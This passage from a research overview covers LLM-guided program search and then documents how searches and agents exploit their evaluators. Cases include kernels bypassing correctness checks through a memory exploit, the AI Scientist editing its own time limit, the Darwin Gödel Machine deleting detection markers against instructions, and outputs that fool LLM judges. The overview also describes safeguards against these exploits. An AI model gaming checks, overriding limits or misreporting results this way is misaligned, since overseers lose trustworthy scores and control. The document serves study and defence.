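The winning program alone would have been weak evidence that good admissible sets tend to be symmetric. FunSearch is biased toward short programs, and a symmetric set takes less code to describe, so the symmetry could have come from that bias. The second search gave stronger evidence because it applied the symmetry to larger problems and succeeded. It did not explain why symmetric sets do well or show that the best possible sets are symmetric.

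### From one function to whole files

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, runs the same basic loop but gives the language model more to work with and more freedom. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists the main differences.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
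| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Language model | Small; larger ones did not help | Stronger ones help |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also background information and feedback |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Up to hours on many processors |
| Score | One number | Can be several numbers |

Longer files let AlphaEvolve combine several techniques in one program, but make it harder to read. FunSearch's programs were readable partly because people had already written everything except the evolving function, and because the search favored short code.

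### Two ways to use AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several. They used it in two ways, and people can learn much more from the code produced in one than in the other.

In search mode, each program looks for a good object, such as a dense packing of circles. It starts from the best object found so far and runs for a fixed time, for example 100 seconds. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of tests that each take little compute. Early in a run, the programs that score best tend to make large changes to the object, while later ones make fine adjustments. A series of programs often produces the final object, and the last program may have made only small improvements,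 so reading it reveals little about how the object was found. Georgiev and colleagues say that programs from this mode are not easy to interpret.

In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, a program has to construct a good object for any size of the problem. The evaluator tests it on many sizes, so a list of memorized answers does badly. The programs generalized better and were easier to interpret when AlphaEvolve had access to earlier solutions only for small sizes.

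The team used generalizer mode to look for small Kakeya sets. In the version they studied, space is a grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number, and lines that leave the grid on one side come back on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is at most

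p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the construction contains 53 of the 125 points. The construction is slightly smaller than the best one known before. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived the formula and a proof from the program, and a third, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof so that a computer can check it.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, a much-studied topic in number theory. This connection explained why the formula for the size had an irregular error term. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. They found that most of the construction matched a published one after a trivial change of variables, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper.

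The work on Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, depended more on people. AlphaEvolve built a promising set in three dimensions from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analyzing. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and added an argument based on probability. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

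### Understanding the object or the program

Search mode also led to a paper by Tao on the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture. He learned from the object that AlphaEvolve found. The object has a precise definition, so mathematicians can check its properties and look for patterns in it without knowing how the program found it.

Understanding a program is therefore different from understanding the object it produces. In the cap set work, people read the program first and used it to understand the set. In the arithmetic Kakeya work, they could ignore the program. For the four-dimensional Kakeya sets, people had a formula for the points but needed a proof that used elliptic curves to show how many points there were.

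People can ignore the program only when they want the object it produced. They have to understand or test a program they will keep using, such as a bin packing rule that will run on new items or an optimizer that will train future models.

### DiscoPOP, a loss function with a bump

DiscoPOP is a program of this kind. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write loss functions for preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. For each pair, let ρ measure how far training has shifted the model toward the better answer:

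ρ = log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, and p₀ is the same probability before training. A standard method, direct preference optimization (unrelated to Discovered Policy Optimisation in the previous section), uses the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β is a constant. This loss always falls as ρ rises. DiscoPOP mixes it with a second loss:

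loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s × exp(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−βρ / 0.05))

The weight s is close to 0 when the model has moved toward the worse answer and close to 1 when it has moved toward the better one. The formula therefore switches from the standard loss to an exponential one as the model improves.

The switch from the standard loss to the exponential loss creates a bump in DiscoPOP's loss. When βρ is 0, the standard loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1, so shifting weight to the exponential loss raises the total faster than the decline in the two losses lowers it. DiscoPOP's loss is about 0.79 when βρ is −0.12, rises to 0.85 at 0 and 0.88 at 0.07, and returns to 0.79 only at about 0.24. Training starts at ρ = 0, where the loss increases with ρ, so for a single pair, a small step that reduces the loss moves the model toward the worse answer.

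DiscoPOP still did well on several tasks that the search had not used. Lu, Holt and colleagues suggested that the bump might help by adding randomness or by acting as a kind of curriculum, but they did not show this. They also found that training could fail when β was far from the value used in the search. People can read all of DiscoPOP and know one way it fails, but they have only a tentative explanation of why it works.

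### Evolution compared with independent samples

Researchers can test how much repeated selection and editing add to a language model's own ideas by comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling, in which the model writes many programs without seeing earlier ones and the best is kept. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons have been unfair to independent sampling. The comparisons allowed both methods the same number of programs, but an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and so uses more tokens. In the paper's own runs, one evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and one independent sample took about 4,000 to 6,000.

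Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, with 40 runs for each combination of system and task. They gave both methods the same number of tokens, which allowed about six times as many independent samples as evolved programs. They also removed programs that had exploited the evaluator. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, as a range across the three systems. The second model was Claude Haiku 4.5 for the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the others.

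| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Sending data between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, so on four of the five tasks, using an evaluator to choose among the model's first ideas worked nearly as well as evolution. Evolution helped more on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program kept producing better ones.

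Counting tokens instead of programs explains only a small part of this result. Evolution's average advantage was only 9% with equal numbers of programs, and it fell to 7% with equal tokens. Extra samples helped little because sampling had almost stopped improving, and the last doubling of samples added less than 4% on every task. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a longer comparison might favor it. The results with Gemini show that the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

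These results resemble those from architecture search, where random choices did well once people had filled the search space with good parts. A language model trained on a great deal of code can similarly give a search good ideas to start from. But this comparison does little to explain the cap set results, which came from a much weaker model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that their model used little of the problem's context and mostly supplied varied programs that were sometimes slightly better than earlier ones. They thought the discoveries came from accumulating these small improvements.

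Information in the prompt can matter as much as the search method. In one experiment on two-dimensional Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve found only fairly large sets until Georgiev and colleagues said in the prompt that a specific smaller size was possible. They did not explain how to reach that size, but AlphaEvolve immediately found smaller sets and eventually reached it.

### A spanning tree algorithm with a human edit

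In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that proving theorems was outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to give a partial proof a useful score. Algorithms whose main advantage is a guarantee about every possible input are also hard to score, because no number of test runs can establish the guarantee. By late 2026, language models were finding such algorithms and proving their guarantees.

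*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presents an algorithm whose main ideas came from the model GPT-6.2 Astra. It finds a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that an earlier algorithm achieved this using random choices, but that the fastest previous algorithm without them was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function. That factor grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network in practice. An evaluator that timed programs could hardly have detected the improvement.

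Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it. People simplified Lion in a similar way, but Khanna, Putterman and Song had to understand an argument well enough to rewrite it.

### How people worked through the 9/4 algorithm

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased internal model. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, a post on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found a proof on her own subject impossible to read without AI help.

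One result was a faster way to multiply matrices. The usual method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of further work had reduced it to about 2.371, and OpenAI's proof lowered it to 2.25.

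The proof showed that a suitable algorithm exists without constructing one, so at first there was no program to read. Outside researchers soon published their own versions. On October 22, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explained the proof and extended it from complex numbers to every field (any number system with the usual four operations). Eight days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructed an explicit algorithm. In November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler proof that avoids some of the original's abstract theory.

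Pass's version makes the central trick easy to follow. Suppose we want to multiply 3 by each of 2, 5, 4 and 7. We can combine these numbers into two polynomials, where ε stands for a vanishingly small number:

E₁ = 2 − 5z + 7εz, E₂ = 5 − 4z

Multiplying both by 3 gives 6 − 15z + 21εz and 15 − 12z. If we multiply the second result by z and add it to the first, the terms with 15 cancel:

6 + 21εz − 12z²

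This contains three of the answers, 6, 12 and 21. The fourth, 15, is at the start of the second result. The cancellation leaves the place at z empty, so the extra product with 7 fits there.

Two multiplications have produced four answers, but nothing is saved yet, because each polynomial has two coefficients to multiply. The saving appears when polynomials with many coefficients replace the single numbers. Then c multiplications give c + 2 answers, while the combined polynomials are only one coefficient longer than the shortest inputs. One of the answers is only part of a product, but Pass shows how to use it. Repeating the trick in many variables gives an algorithm with any exponent above

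3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 2 the formula gives 3, no better than the usual method. For c = 10 it gives about 2.367, which is below the earlier record, and for c = 100 about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the formula approaches 9/4, which is where the number in OpenAI's theorem comes from.

People can also describe the limits of this algorithm and the method behind it. The algorithm is correct for all matrices, but Pass notes that the constants hidden in its running time are so large that it has no practical use. Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4.

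That left open whether a different method could do better. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that none can, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. In a blog post of November 25, 2026, Aaronson treats the result as settled. He expects it may take people years to understand the solutions AI systems are now producing. Specialists needed only a few weeks to understand the faster algorithm.

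## How do searches exploit the tests that score them?

Most documented exploits rely on an assumption about the test that people did not enforce. They assumed, for example, that a program could not alter the evaluator's memory, or that code marked as off-limits would stay unchanged. Because only the best of thousands of candidates wins, a flaw that very few of them exploit can still decide the result.

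### A circuit that received radio signals

The problem is older than program search with language models. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it along with 25 other cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working on them.

Bird and Layzell ran a search that connected transistors through a board of programmable switches. They left out capacitors, which engineers would normally use to set the frequency, to see whether evolution could find another way. The evaluator gave credit for any measurable output, for a frequency close to the target of 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping the frequency steady. It sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, long enough for about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

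One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when Bird and Layzell looked at its output on an oscilloscope, which draws a signal over time, the frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating a wave itself. Metal tracks on the board worked as an antenna. Some of these signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

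Bird and Layzell had assumed that any signal at the output came from the circuit. This would have been true in a simulation, where there are no nearby computers unless someone adds them. They published the receiver as a finding in its own right, so they had no earlier score to correct.

### Candidates that alter the evaluator's memory

If a candidate's code shares memory with the evaluator, it may be able to change the data that the evaluator relies on.

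On some problems in FunSearch, the evaluator compared a candidate's output with a stored correct answer. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that some candidates found this answer in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Others altered their own inputs, or variables outside the function they were supposed to improve. The team saw these exploits itself, but Novikov does not say how it noticed them or how often they occurred, and he mentions no published result that had to change.

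A memory flaw also led to a public correction. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search that writes kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU. The system tried to make each kernel faster than the equivalent code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, while producing the same output. Sakana AI reported speedups on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times, and said that some operations ran at least 50 times as fast. The announcement emphasized speedups of 10 to 100 times.

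People outside the company soon found that some of the kernels did not work. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined several of them and discovered that the system had bypassed the correctness check. By February 24, Sakana had confirmed in a statement that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the check "in a number of cases" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

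Days before Sakana's announcement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which tested language models on similar tasks. The best kernel that any model produced for each problem gave an overall speedup of about 2 times, a figure readers could compare with Sakana's claims.

In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the search on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known flaws. On a stricter benchmark they built, the largest speedup for the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, was about 2.5 times. Sakana AI's project page now shows the revised paper's abstract, which does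 not repeat the original figures.

The corrected average of 1.49 does not confirm the first report, even though it is close to the original median of 1.52. The two numbers come from different versions of the system and different sets of tasks, and a few absurdly high values hardly change a median.

The original kernels also remained in a public archive of about 30,000. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how another team used this archive for comparison a year later. For each of 59 problems, the team reviewed the code of the fastest kernel listed as correct. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

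### Answers that pass without doing the work

Some exploits take advantage of what the evaluator fails to check, without altering the evaluator itself. Sakana's 250 tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and Lange and colleagues credit METR with noticing that about 40 of them had problems. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could hide the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In others, the output hardly changed when the random inputs did. Each task also used only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could pass without working in general. In the revised search, kernels that exploited such flaws appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch.

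*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, lists other common patterns. In one, a model that should write its own code in CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's GPUs, calls ready-made operations instead, so the output is correct but the model has not done the task.

FunSearch produced candidates that exposed similar gaps. Some returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals, and others returned identical vectors, which triggered an edge case in the scoring function.

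*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of such a failure. When a language model reads a long text, it stores numbers for every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to discard. Poudel and colleagues had a language model write eviction policies and scored them on RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can find information in long texts.

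In two of four runs, the winning policy was supposed to discard 88% of the tokens but scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored when it kept them all. Poudel and colleagues were suspicious, so they counted the tokens each policy had kept and found that neither had discarded any. Both programs ranked the tokens but left out the final step of selecting the highest-ranked ones. The evaluator accepted the full list because it never checked the length.

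The researchers added a length check that rejects such policies as invalid. They also restored the missing step in both programs and tested them again. The table compares the results with the best hand-designed policy in the test and with FRC, the policy they present as their main result.

| Policy | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens discarded | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| FRC | 84.6 | 84.6 |
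| Best hand-designed policy | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Winner of the first affected run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Winner of the second affected run | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The exploit had hidden how bad the second policy was. A policy that keeps every token gets the same score however it ranks them, so the score no longer distinguished good rankings from poor ones. Poudel and colleagues found the error before publication and report the score of 95.6 only as an example of what went wrong.

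### Limits and locked code that candidates could edit

People often tell a system which parts of its surroundings to leave alone, or simply expect it to leave them alone. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana and two universities, writes and runs machine learning experiments and drafts papers about them. Its developers gave each experiment two hours. In one run, the system reached this limit and edited its own code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another, it added a command that made its script start itself again and again until it crashed.

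The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such edits are easy to spot and fix at current levels of ability. They mention no published result that depended on the edits. The edits changed how long experiments could run, which gave the system a better chance of finishing but did not directly raise its score.

Poudel and colleagues met a similar problem in a later run of 1,500 attempts. They had put the code that selects tokens outside the part of the program that the search was supposed to edit, and had marked the boundary. At attempt 1,073, the best policy scored 90.7, close to FRC's 91.2, while discarding 83% of the tokens. At attempt 1,264, a new best policy scored 95.6, the same as the model scored without discarding any tokens. It had dropped the same final step as before, this time by changing the code outside the boundary.

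The markers did not prevent edits to the locked code, because the prompt included no warning that any code was off-limits and the software that applied the language model's edits did not reject changes outside the markers. A length check catches the false score but does not protect the rest of the locked code, so Poudel and colleagues recommend enforcing the boundary in both the prompt and the editing software. They threw out the false winner and reported the policy from attempt 1,073, which the search had already dropped.

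### Evidence that the candidate produces itself

An evaluator can also fail because it relies on records that the candidate controls. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting variants. In a side experiment, they used it to reduce imaginary tool calls. When its input got very long, the agent's language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

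To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever the agent really used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each variant could earn up to 2 points, one for showing no imitated calls and one for using real tools throughout.

One variant got the full 2 points after only two rounds of changes, without fixing the original problem. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers in its records to copy, so the check detected no errors. Another variant scored 1.67 by actually reducing the errors, for example by deleting imitated tool calls from the output. Zhang and colleagues noticed the exploit themselves and published the edit that caused it. They never presented the perfect score as a success, so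 no published number had to change.

The researchers hid the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. They report more frequent exploits when they left the code visible, but give no counts.

A language model that evaluates candidates can be misled by descriptions included with them. In ACES, another system that Dharna and colleagues describe, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labeled the skills each puzzle required, with the goal of building a collection that covered many combinations of skills. When the system started with only three puzzles, the first model began writing simple programs with comments that listed unrelated advanced skills, and the second model copied the lists. The developers discovered this while testing parts of the system separately and fixed it by showing the second model only the code.

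### Why these cases give no rates

Sakana's is the only one of these cases known to have changed a published number, and the only one in which outsiders found the exploit. This pattern partly reflects how cases become public, because developers can report only the exploits they have caught. If nobody notices an exploit, the result stays in the literature as a success.

The exploits that people caught also tended to be extreme. A 100-fold speedup or a cache policy that loses nothing invites suspicion, but an exploit that made a kernel seem 10% faster would look like an ordinary improvement.

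Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 cases for being surprising. Sixteen are new accounts from the researchers involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behavior, so it is good evidence that exploits arise in ordinary research. It also leaves out searches in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate how often exploits occur. Reports from mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve and found exploits to be a frequent problem have the same limitation.

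Other researchers have started to measure directly how often tests can be exploited. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. Leading models given only the task description could exploit 323 of them, or 16%. This figure measures how many tests are exploitable, not how often a search would exploit them when it could also solve the task honestly.

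*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by three leading models to optimize GPU kernels and other algorithms. It looks for improvements in the score available to the agent that do not carry over to a separate set of realistic tasks. This method can detect small exploits as well as large ones, but an ordinary failure to generalize can look the same.

### Why a search finds rare flaws

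Exploits don't have to be common to affect a search. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. The probability that 2,000 independent candidates include at least one exploit is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

The search returns only the highest-scoring candidate, so its final result also has an 86% chance of being an exploit. Someone who inspected 20 candidates at random would have only a 2% chance of seeing one. Random spot checks can therefore make a search appear to be working well when its final result is an exploit.

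Larger searches can find rarer flaws. If FunSearch's roughly one million samples were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being an exploit, the search would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Candidates in a real search are not independent, because the search makes new candidates by modifying high-scoring ones. This can make an exploit much more likely. Suppose an exploit requires two changes to a program, and each appears in one new candidate in 1,000. If candidates were independent, about one in a million would have both. But if the first change already improves the score, the search keeps it and builds on it. The search then needs about 1,000 candidates on average to get the first change and another 1,000 to get the second.

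Selection also spreads an exploit once it has appeared, because descendants of the candidate that won by using it can inherit it. Lower-scoring candidates that don't use the exploit drop out, as the policy from attempt 1,073 did.

Shared ancestry can also make an exploit less likely. If 2,000 candidates consist of 20 families of near-copies, and the members of each family either all have the flaw or all lack it, the search has only 20 independent chances to find the exploit. At the same rate of one in 1,000 per family, the probability of finding it falls from 86% to 2%. The simple calculation shows that rare flaws matter, but it can't be used to predict what a particular search will do.

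The rate of exploits also depends on the proposer. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, with rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent passed the test 40% of the time by staying on the first level and eating a creature that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed their appearance at random until one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the test. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore more thoroughly and so encounter rarer features of the game.

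### Does cheating imply intent?

Unlike cheating in the everyday sense, exploiting a test doesn't require knowing the rule or choosing to break it. The collapse of DARTS into skip connections, for example, came from gradient descent on a score that measured the wrong network.

Random mutation and selection can produce behavior that looks like deliberate deception. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues reported an experiment with self-copying computer programs, which Dharna and colleagues also describe. The researchers wanted to prevent mutations that sped up copying, so they tested every mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs and to resume afterward. Mutation changed the programs at random, without any understanding of the test, and those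 that stopped copying during it survived.

A language model is different because it can read code, follow instructions and use what it knows about programming. Some FunSearch candidates called functions whose names the model had apparently guessed. Novikov thinks searches in which a language model writes code are probably more prone to exploits than searches over more restricted objects.

However, a language model's involvement does not show that a particular exploit was intentional. The model in the cache search ran with its reasoning mode off, and nobody had told it that some code was off-limits. Leaving out the last step of a selection is a common programming mistake. A single careless edit, followed by selection for high scores, is enough to explain both failures.

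The Darwin Gödel Machine provides somewhat stronger evidence, because the agent removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. It may have been trying to raise its score, or it may have forgotten the instruction while improving its records. The comments in the edit describe a switch from text markers to a "structured format", which is a normal way to tidy up code, and the agent could not see the function that checked for the markers. The AI Scientist's edit was clearly aimed at getting past the time limit, but we don't know whether the model treated the limit as a rule or as a setting it was free to change.

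Comparing edits made with the checks hidden and with them visible is more informative than examining any single edit. Blind mutation produces the same changes equally often whether or not the evaluator's code is visible, so a difference in how often they appear means the model used what it read. The model could still be doing what programmers do when they write code to pass a test they have been given. Zhang and colleagues give no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

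Hiding the evaluator may become less effective as models gain experience with tests in general. The US standards agency NIST warns that models may have had chances during training to learn how to exploit tests. Such a model could guess how an unfamiliar test works and try an exploit that had succeeded elsewhere.

People can reject a false score without knowing whether the exploit was intentional, but the answer affects what they should expect next. With blind mutation, the risk depends on how often random changes hit a flaw, and fixing one flaw does not make the proposer any better at finding others. By contrast, a language model pursuing the score can use the error message from a failed exploit to choose the next one.

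## Which safeguards against exploits work?

The most durable safeguards remove the means of exploiting a test, so nobody has to recognize the exploit afterward. For example, if the evaluator supplies its own loss function, a candidate can't improve its score by rewriting the one in its code. Even these safeguards cover only the parts of a test that people thought to protect. Reviewers, judges and extra tests catch many exploits but miss some, and a larger search has more chances to find the ones they miss.

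### Fixing the conditions of the test

*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) ran a program search on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Using eight GPUs, a program has to bring the model's loss on validation text down to 3.28. It could cheat by choosing easier text or by replacing the loss function with one that always returns a low number.

To prevent this, the evaluator itself sets the training data, validation data, validation sequence length and loss function each time it runs a program, overriding whatever the candidate's code contains. It also blocks changes to the masks that stop the model from reading later tokens or other documents, which prevents one cause of the leaks that ASI-Arch had to test for.

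This is a firmer barrier than marking code off-limits, because editing the protected lines has no effect. It also prevents the search from making real discoveries in those lines. Jin and colleagues accept that their search can't invent a better loss function, and suggest that a later version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the standard one.

The search tried about 900 programs. The best trained the model in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record, so improvement was still possible under the restrictions. But the goal of the search was to train a model quickly, not to break the protections, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they would withstand a determined attack.

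Fixed conditions also can't correct a badly chosen score. This search ranked programs by their average time per training step multiplied by their final loss. A program with 10% shorter steps and a 5% higher loss would therefore rank above its parent, even if it missed the target loss of 3.28. Jin and colleagues had to apply the target separately when they compared training times.

Another way to fix conditions is to limit what the proposer can edit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when language models could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. In one case, a program meant to balance the load among a model's experts, which are subnetworks that each handle part of the input, got a good score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. But limiting the proposer to small edits is not enough by itself, because the cache search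 by Poudel and colleagues did so and still changed locked code.

### Review by a second agent

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces Vesper, a program search in which a second agent reads each candidate's code after scoring. If the second agent decides that a candidate exploited the evaluator, Vesper bars that candidate from becoming a parent, so the exploit can't spread to descendants.

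Vesper was tested on the standard problem of placing 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each version ran twice with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some versions, the proposer could also look up the results of earlier trials. The table shows the best sum of radii, leaving out any score above 3 in the runs without review.

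| Proposer | Could look up earlier trials | Candidates flagged | Best with review | Best without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without review, the stronger model's highest raw score was over 10 billion, which is impossible. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's, which limits the sum of the 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Discarding every score above 3 therefore couldn't reject a valid solution, and it took almost no computation.

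Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved the stronger model's results, but their table shows a tie in one comparison and a slightly lower score with review in the other. Review also used part of the budget. When the stronger model could not look up earlier trials, it produced 338 candidates with review and 452 without it. Each version was run only twice and the differences were less than 1%, so the experiment doesn't show whether review helps or hurts the search.

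Review could still help catch exploits that produce plausible scores. If the evaluator let circles overlap slightly, a false score of 2.64 would pass the cutoff of 3, and someone would have to examine the code or the packing to notice. The experiment does not measure how many such cases the reviewer missed.

The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, which was also the weaker of the two proposers. It flagged none of its own programs, either because they contained no exploits or because it missed them. Its runs without review produced no impossible scores, so it probably wrote no extreme exploits, but it could have written subtle ones.

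### Language model judges

A judge that relies on what the proposer writes is easy to mislead, as the false skill labels in the puzzle generator ACES showed. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) explains why these labels did so much damage. ACES picked a combination of skills at random and showed the generator existing puzzles with similar labels as examples. A simple puzzle with a false label often landed in a category with few other puzzles, so ACES repeatedly used it as an example, and the misleading descriptions spread.

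In the published system, a language model describes each finished puzzle without being told which skills the generator was targeting. This stops the generator from writing the evidence used to judge it, as does showing the labeling model only the code. Pourcel and colleagues say their approach mitigates the problem, and warn that people can expect exploits wherever a search optimizes feedback from an AI model.

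Pourcel and colleagues measured difficulty in a way that is harder to exploit. Another model tried to solve each puzzle 50 times, and ACES preferred puzzles that it solved rarely but at least once. They point out that even this test has a loophole. A puzzle could accept answers at random, with a 1 in 50 chance for each. It would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one of the 50 attempts, and if it did, it would usually look very hard. They never saw this happen.

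*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a judge used in training a language model to write machine learning programs. In early experiments, rewards on difficult tasks plateaued at a very low level, especially for smaller models. The developers found that the models were exploiting the tests, for example by submitting a shuffled copy of the sample file that shows the answer format.

The developers then had another model, o3-mini, judge each program before it ran. If the judge detects an exploit, the program does not run and the model that wrote it receives a reward of −0.5, while ordinary scores earn rewards between 0 and 1. Checking first saves computing time, and the penalty teaches the model to avoid exploits that the judge recognizes. Training also reinforces any successful exploit that the judge misses, so the judge's error rate matters a great deal, but the description of the judge does not give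 it.

Other researchers fixed their judges, but only after noticing that a search or a model in training had learned to fool them. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored how unsafe each answer was, and the search found prompts that made the classifier label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which was harder to fool. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its output with complicated code that led the judge to approve wrong answers, and adding a check on style stopped this.

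### Held-out tests, file checks and human review

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares several ways of detecting exploits on the same programs. The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let the agents read and edit the visible tests. They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and ran these after the agent finished. They also flagged any change to the test files and asked language models whether each solution was an exploit. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

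Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several correct answers. Exploits were far more common on these problems, which account for nine of the 14 confirmed exploits in the published breakdowns.

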